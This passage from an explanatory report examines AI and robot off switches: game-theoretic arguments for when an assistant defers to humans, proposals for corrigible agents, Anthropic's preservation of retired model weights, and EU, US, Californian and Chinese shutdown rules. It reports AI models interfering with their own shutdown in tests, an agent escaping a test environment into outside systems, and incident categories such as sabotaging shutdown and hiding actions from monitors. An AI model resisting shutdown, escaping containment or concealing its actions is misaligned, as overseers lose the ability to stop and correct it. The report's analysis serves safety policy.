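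Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that even a correctly built robot might not defer. A robot that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may prefer not to learn more, because new evidence could mislead it. The human's answer could also be wrong, for example because the robot mishears it or the human is lying. In one of Neth's examples, an assistant considers booking a hotel whose value to its user is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40, and asking is worth 40.5 if the answer is always right. With a chance ε of a misleading answer, asking is worth:

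40.5 − 41ε

Asking is therefore worse if more than about 1.2 per cent of answers are misleading. The assistant loses very little here by not asking, but the same reasoning could lead an AI to make a permanent change to the environment without asking. Whether the AI asks depends on its initial beliefs, which may be as hard to specify correctly as the human's preferences.

Even a perfectly rational human may lack information that the robot has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant with code for deleting files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely:

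| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best to approve on the new system and refuse on the old one, for an average of 1. If the assistant runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, the average rises to 1.75. Under the best joint strategy, the assistant therefore acts without asking half the time. Giving the user more information can make the assistant defer even less. But if the assistant can tell the user everything it knows, it can safely leave the decision to the user. A robot's stop panel should therefore show what the robot has detected, although a dishonest or compromised robot could misuse that display.

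Some researchers want robots to put obeying shutdown commands above everything else. According to Perez, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty* proves that no finite penalty can guarantee this, because a large enough reward could outweigh it. The designer instead has to rank the stop command above every other goal. In the extended game, a robot with this ranking would defer however large c was. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a robot can accept shutdown even when it and the human have different information. The proof allows for small errors in learning and planning, but still depends on training the robot to have the right goals.

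*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes giving an AI the main goal of being turned off. The AI does useful work while it is too weak to reach that goal by itself, and shuts itself down if it becomes capable enough to escape its restrictions. But it might first create other powerful AI systems to make sure it stays off. A physical robot with this goal might also behave badly to make someone press the switch. Researchers disagree about whether to forbid any incentive for an AI to seek shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the requirement that an AI never encourage its own shutdown, because shutdown may be desirable if the AI would otherwise cause a catastrophe.

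### Preserving retired AI models

Some AI models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests, although Perez notes that the scenarios were artificial and do not show how common this is in practice. The AI company Anthropic cited the risk of such behaviour when it announced on 4 November 2025 that it would keep the weights of retired models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with them and suitable computers can run the model again. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) covers all publicly released models and all models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists.

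Anthropic's other reasons are that some users value particular models, that researchers can still learn from old ones and, most speculatively, that the models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. The company also promises to interview models before retiring them and record their preferences, but it does not promise to act on them.

By preserving the weights of retired models, Anthropic is in effect choosing a reversible shutdown over erasure. Anthropic describes this as a small, low-cost step, whereas the cost of keeping models available to the public grows roughly in proportion to their number. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, said the commitment to preserve weights went beyond anything other AI laboratories had done. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users. Anthropic's *An update on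 our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* does not commit to doing the same for every model.

In the extended game, preservation lowers c. With a 10 per cent error rate, reducing c from 20 to 5 raises the value of deferring from 1.6 to 5.5, which makes deferring better than acting. Preservation has this effect only if the model knows about the promise, believes it and cares about running again later. A robot that cares only about delivering a parcel today fails whether its owner stores it for ten years or wipes it. Anthropic's announcement does not include a test of whether the promise changes how models behave.

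Preserved weights also need protection, because a thief could run a model that its developer had retired as unsafe. For most robots, though, preservation takes little extra effort, since the manufacturer already has a copy of the software. The owner only needs to back up what the individual robot has learned, and can skip this backup if the data is too sensitive to keep.

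## What laws require of off switches

When lawmakers talk about kill switches, they nearly always mean stopping a system without erasing it. A bill in the US Congress would require large AI companies to keep a model's weights whenever the government orders a shutdown, and EU rules will soon require some robots to keep records that a wipe could erase. Anthropic has voluntarily promised to keep the weights of its retired models.

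### The European Parliament's call for kill switches

On 16 February 2017, the European Parliament adopted a resolution on civil law rules for robots by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. Most of it deals with who should pay when a robot causes damage, and its best-known suggestion was that the most sophisticated robots might one day count as "electronic persons". An annex contains a proposed licence under which designers should build in obvious kill switches "consistent with reasonable design objectives". The annex also includes a code of conduct for engineers, which describes reversibility as a necessary condition of control. This means that users should be able to undo what a robot has done, a principle that would have been hard to reconcile with self-destruction.

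The resolution had no legal force. Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to propose binding rules, but the Commission never proposed the licence. It proposed a directive on liability for AI in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The idea of a stop function survived in the 2019 ethics guidelines of the Commission's expert group on AI, which asked developers whether their system had a stop button or another way to abort an operation safely. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, made such a function mandatory for some systems.

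### Stop functions in EU law

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that the people in charge can interrupt them with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. The safe-state requirement suits walking robots because it lets designers keep the motors on.

The duty does not apply yet. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone it from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own EU safety rules. They also agreed that the Act would largely stop applying directly to machinery, and that the Commission would add AI requirements under the machinery rules instead. Many industrial robots may therefore never come under Article 14 itself.

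For most robots, the more important law is the EU's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230, which applies from 20 January 2027. Its emergency-stop rules barely differ from those in the 2006 directive it replaces, and engineers who follow ISO 13850 will recognise most of them, including the requirement for a deliberate reset. Where necessary, the stop must also trigger protective movements or allow someone to trigger them. That provision could cover a humanoid that kneels before cutting its power.

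The Regulation also has new rules for autonomous mobile machines. Where a supervisor is needed, they must be able to stop and restart the machine remotely or send it to a safe position. These controls must work only when the supervisor can see the area where the machine moves, either directly or through cameras. This would rule out restarting a forklift from another building without checking whether someone is under the forks.

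An emergency wipe could conflict with the EU's record-keeping rules. Under the Machinery Regulation, control systems must keep data on the decisions of safety software for a year, and a log of interventions and new versions of that software for five years. Under the AI Act, if a high-risk system has caused a serious incident, its provider must inform the authorities before altering it in a way that could affect a later investigation, such as by wiping it. A company might avoid the problem by storing the records outside the robot, or by encrypting them separately so that they survive a wipe.

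The EU's new product liability rules, which cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, count the destruction of private data as damage. If a faulty sensor caused a household robot to wipe its owner's recordings, the manufacturer might have to pay compensation.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

In the United States, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would require the largest AI companies to be able to shut down their own systems. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas. The Department of Homeland Security would order a shutdown, and the company would carry it out. As Anadolu Agency points out, the government would not have a shutdown button of its own.

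A system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices and the company offers it to others, for example as an online service. The company must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. The department would have to update these definitions within 90 days of the law taking effect and every year after that.

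Four kinds of event count as a covered incident, provided they happen outside structured testing:

- someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- the system conceals an ability, intention or action from the mechanism that monitors it or shuts it down;
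- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights.

Only the second requires any harm, so the government could act on a warning sign. It would still have to determine that an incident had occurred before issuing an emergency order, and a credible risk would not be enough. The department could, however, consider such risks when it writes the general rules on what companies must be able to do.

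An order has to be proportionate. In a mild case, the company might block a single account or slow the system down. In a more serious one, it might disable one capability, such as running code, and move customers to an earlier version. It would shut the whole system down only in the most serious cases. The department must consider whether such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure, for example if a hospital's robots depended on the model.

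After an order, the company must preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the operating data the system records about itself. It must also notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it has complied. The department then verifies compliance by audit or inspection. The bill does not require the company to erase anything, so in the terms used for robots, it requires a hold. It sets no procedure for lifting the order and no period for keeping the weights.

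Fines reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company that barely meets the revenue test earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the higher fine could be nearly 15 times its daily revenue. But a company that earned more than $7.3 billion a year from its system would still take in more than the maximum fine. For such a company, the department's power to refer the case to the Attorney General, who can ask a court to intervene, may be the stronger threat.

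The bill has not become law. By 19 October it had twelve cosponsors from both parties and no recorded votes, according to the *AI Kill Switch Act* page on PRIA, a bill tracker. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) reports that it was still in the Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current term ends on 3 January. If that fails, he can reintroduce it in the next House, where his party will have control and he will chair the Democratic caucus.

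### What the bill would mean for a robot

The bill covers large commercial AI systems, whatever their use, and does not mention robots. It could apply to a robot maker that built a covered model into its machines and offered them as an online service, but few would earn $500 million a year that way. It would not cover a factory arm running its own small program, however dangerous the arm was.

Even if a robot depends on a covered model, the order would stop only the model. If the model runs in a data centre and chooses each movement, the robot loses its instructions at whatever moment the company carries out the order. A cart with a heartbeat cut-off would brake, but a humanoid holding a crate would need a program of its own to put the crate down. If the robot runs a downloaded copy of the model, switching off the developer's servers would not affect it. The bill deals with this only indirectly,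 by requiring the department to consider how companies distribute model weights when it decides which systems to cover.

### Ted Lieu's reasons and Adam Thierer's objections

The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), presents the break-in as proof that the danger is no longer theoretical. Lieu argues that AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions, such as making payments or controlling transport, and that it can resist human intervention. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer, a technology policy researcher at the R Street Institute, says that by most accounts the system did what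 it had been told to do and found security holes along the way. He accepts that the breach raised real concerns but doesn't think it justifies the government imposing a switch in advance.

The incident is an awkward example for Lieu because his bill might not have covered it. As Broadband Breakfast notes, the model was unreleased and the break-in began during an internal test. The bill excludes red-teaming, a form of adversarial testing, but its definition requires a controlled environment, so one could argue that the test ended when the agent left that environment. However, the bill also excludes "other structured testing" without defining it, and it covers only systems that a company offers to others. Congress could close this gap by covering models in development, where a dangerous ability is likely to appear first.

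Thierer also doubts that the government could act quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. The bill's deadlines support him, because a company would have 15 days to report an incident, and an agent could have finished whatever it was doing by then. The sponsors have a better argument in the other half of the bill, which would require companies to keep a working shutdown that their own engineers could use within minutes, without waiting for the government.

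The two sides make opposite predictions about competition. Mark Beall, who runs the AI Policy Network, a supporter of the bill, compares shutdown controls to the brakes that allow a car to go fast. He argues that customers will trust AI with more important work if its developer can stop it. Thierer expects companies to do only the legal minimum instead of competing on safety. He also fears that American developers will fall behind Chinese ones, which US law does not govern, and points to commercial drones, where years of approvals held American firms back. The drone comparison is weak because the bill doesn't require companies to get approval before releasing a model. His point about minimum standards is harder to dismiss, particularly because the bill does not itself require companies to test the shutdown regularly.

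Thierer's most serious objection is that any government-mandated kill switch over an information system would be extremely dangerous if misused, and he also raises concerns about free speech. Reason adds that an "internet kill switch" proposed in 2010 failed partly because of similar fears. The bill offers some protection, since a company can ask the department to reconsider an order within 48 hours and can challenge it in a federal appeals court within 60 days. But a request for reconsideration does not suspend the order, and it is treated as denied if the department fails to answer within five days. The definition of an incident is also loose enough to invite misuse, since almost any software could be accused of concealing an action from a monitor.

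The sponsors can reply that the government already shuts systems down without a proper procedure. According to Lieu's office, the Commerce Department had to use an export law "awkwardly" to shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities. An order made under a law with a defined trigger, a report to Congress and a right of appeal would probably be easier to challenge than an improvised one. This is a good argument for writing the power into law, though it would be more convincing if the bill defined an incident more narrowly and gave each order an expiry date.

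### California's plan for a tested off switch

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly. He returned to the idea on 18 September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident and other break-ins by AI agents, in *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The order gave state officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, but it does not require anyone to install a kill switch (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*).

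Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) reports that one of the assigned tasks was to advance a kill switch for frontier models. An independent organisation would verify the switch's effectiveness on an ongoing basis, which addresses the risk of it breaking unnoticed. An inspector could make a company shut down the copies of a model in one data centre while other data centres carried the load. That would test the commands and the staff, but it would not prove that the company could find and stop every copy at once.

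The experts' recommendations go further than the order. Developers of large systems would have to show that they can shut down their models, and the state could order a shutdown if a company refused to act, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Companies would have to report a critical incident within 48 hours instead of the current 15 days. The state might also assign auditors to companies, because auditors who depend on a company's goodwill have a reason to be lenient. A staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs.

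California's proposed shutdown power has limits that the federal bill lacks. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying Anadolu Agency, says officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The order would take effect at once, but a developer could ask a court to suspend it. The state's emergency office would investigate every shutdown and update its guidance.

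None of this is law, and California cannot yet order such a shutdown. Newsom said on 1 December that he would issue another order the following week to prepare agencies for newly drafted AI bills, according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). His successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably make the decision and has promised to put "real shutdown authority" into law. The new legislature meets briefly on 7 December and then breaks until 4 January, the day Becerra takes office. A legislative expert interviewed in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026) thought a special session before then was unlikely.

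Broadband Breakfast reports that the introduced version of another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as outside audits and incident reporting. One of the bill's sponsors now favours letting states keep stricter rules.

### China's draft for humanoid robots

On 2 December 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology proposed a mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots that work closely with people, for example in childcare or care for the elderly (Stan, 2026, *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*). The public has only a week to comment, from 3 to 9 December.

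The off switch in this draft is a one-touch control that turns off the robot's emotional mode, in which it simulates feelings, but does not stop its movement. The ministry wants to curb "excessive emotional companionship". A humanoid helping someone out of bed could presumably switch to a neutral manner and carry on lifting. That makes the switch much easier to design than an emergency stop, because pressing it at the wrong moment should not make anybody fall. Another of the nine mandatory standards the ministry plans for humanoids covers mechanical safety, a more natural place for rules on stopping the limbs.

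The draft is also the only one of these laws and proposals that would require a wipe. When an owner scraps a robot, its data would have to be permanently erased. Until then, robots would have to encrypt biometric data and delete stored data within set time limits. Erasing data at the end of a robot's life avoids most of the problems of an emergency wipe, because nobody has to decide in a hurry, the robot is already out of use, and a technician can check every computer and memory card. Destroying the encryption key and then erasing every block would be a sensible way to comply.

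Each robot would also carry a tamper-proof identifier so that investigators could trace an incident to whoever was responsible. Unitree is among the companies helping to draft the standard. When Mayoral-Vilches examined its G1, the robot sent sound and images to outside servers without asking for explicit consent. Manufacturers know what their robots can do, but they also benefit from rules that their existing products already meet.

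### How the rules compare

| Law or proposal | Who may trigger it | What must stop | What must be kept | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation (applies from January 2027) | Anyone who can reach the button; for some mobile machines, also a remote supervisor | The hazardous process | Safety software's decisions for one year; log of its versions and interventions for five | Usually the manufacturer; an outside body if a safety function keeps learning |
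| EU AI Act, Article 14 (applies from December 2027 or August 2028) | The people assigned to oversee the system | The AI system, in a safe state | Automatic logs, generally for at least six months | Often the provider itself, under national authorities |
| US AI Kill Switch Act (in committee) | The Department of Homeland Security, through the company | All or part of a large commercial AI system | Weights and telemetry, for no fixed period | The department, after an order |
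| California's recommendations (not binding) | State officials, if the company refuses to act | A dangerous AI model | Presumably records for the state's investigation | Independent organisations, continually |
| China's draft ethics standard (open for comment) | The user | The emotional mode | A tamper-proof identifier; other data only until set deadlines | Regulators, with duties the standard would set |

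The EU's machinery rules give the off switch to whoever is standing next to the robot, while both American proposals give it to officials who may be thousands of kilometres away. A local switch suits dangers that a bystander can see and a distant official may not know about, such as a robot arm pinning a colleague to a wall. Officials are better placed to act if the model controlling the robot has started to hide its actions from its developer, since they may know about this and a bystander has no means of finding out.

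A single robot could come under both kinds of rule. Suppose a humanoid in a German warehouse takes its instructions from an American model, and Homeland Security orders the company running the model to shut it down. The company has to act "as soon as practicable" and notify users as far as it can, but the bill does not require it to warn them before the shutdown. Thirty seconds' notice would be enough for most robots to put down what they are carrying. Without notice, safety would depend on the robot's fallback program and on whether somebody in the warehouse can reach the emergency stop button.
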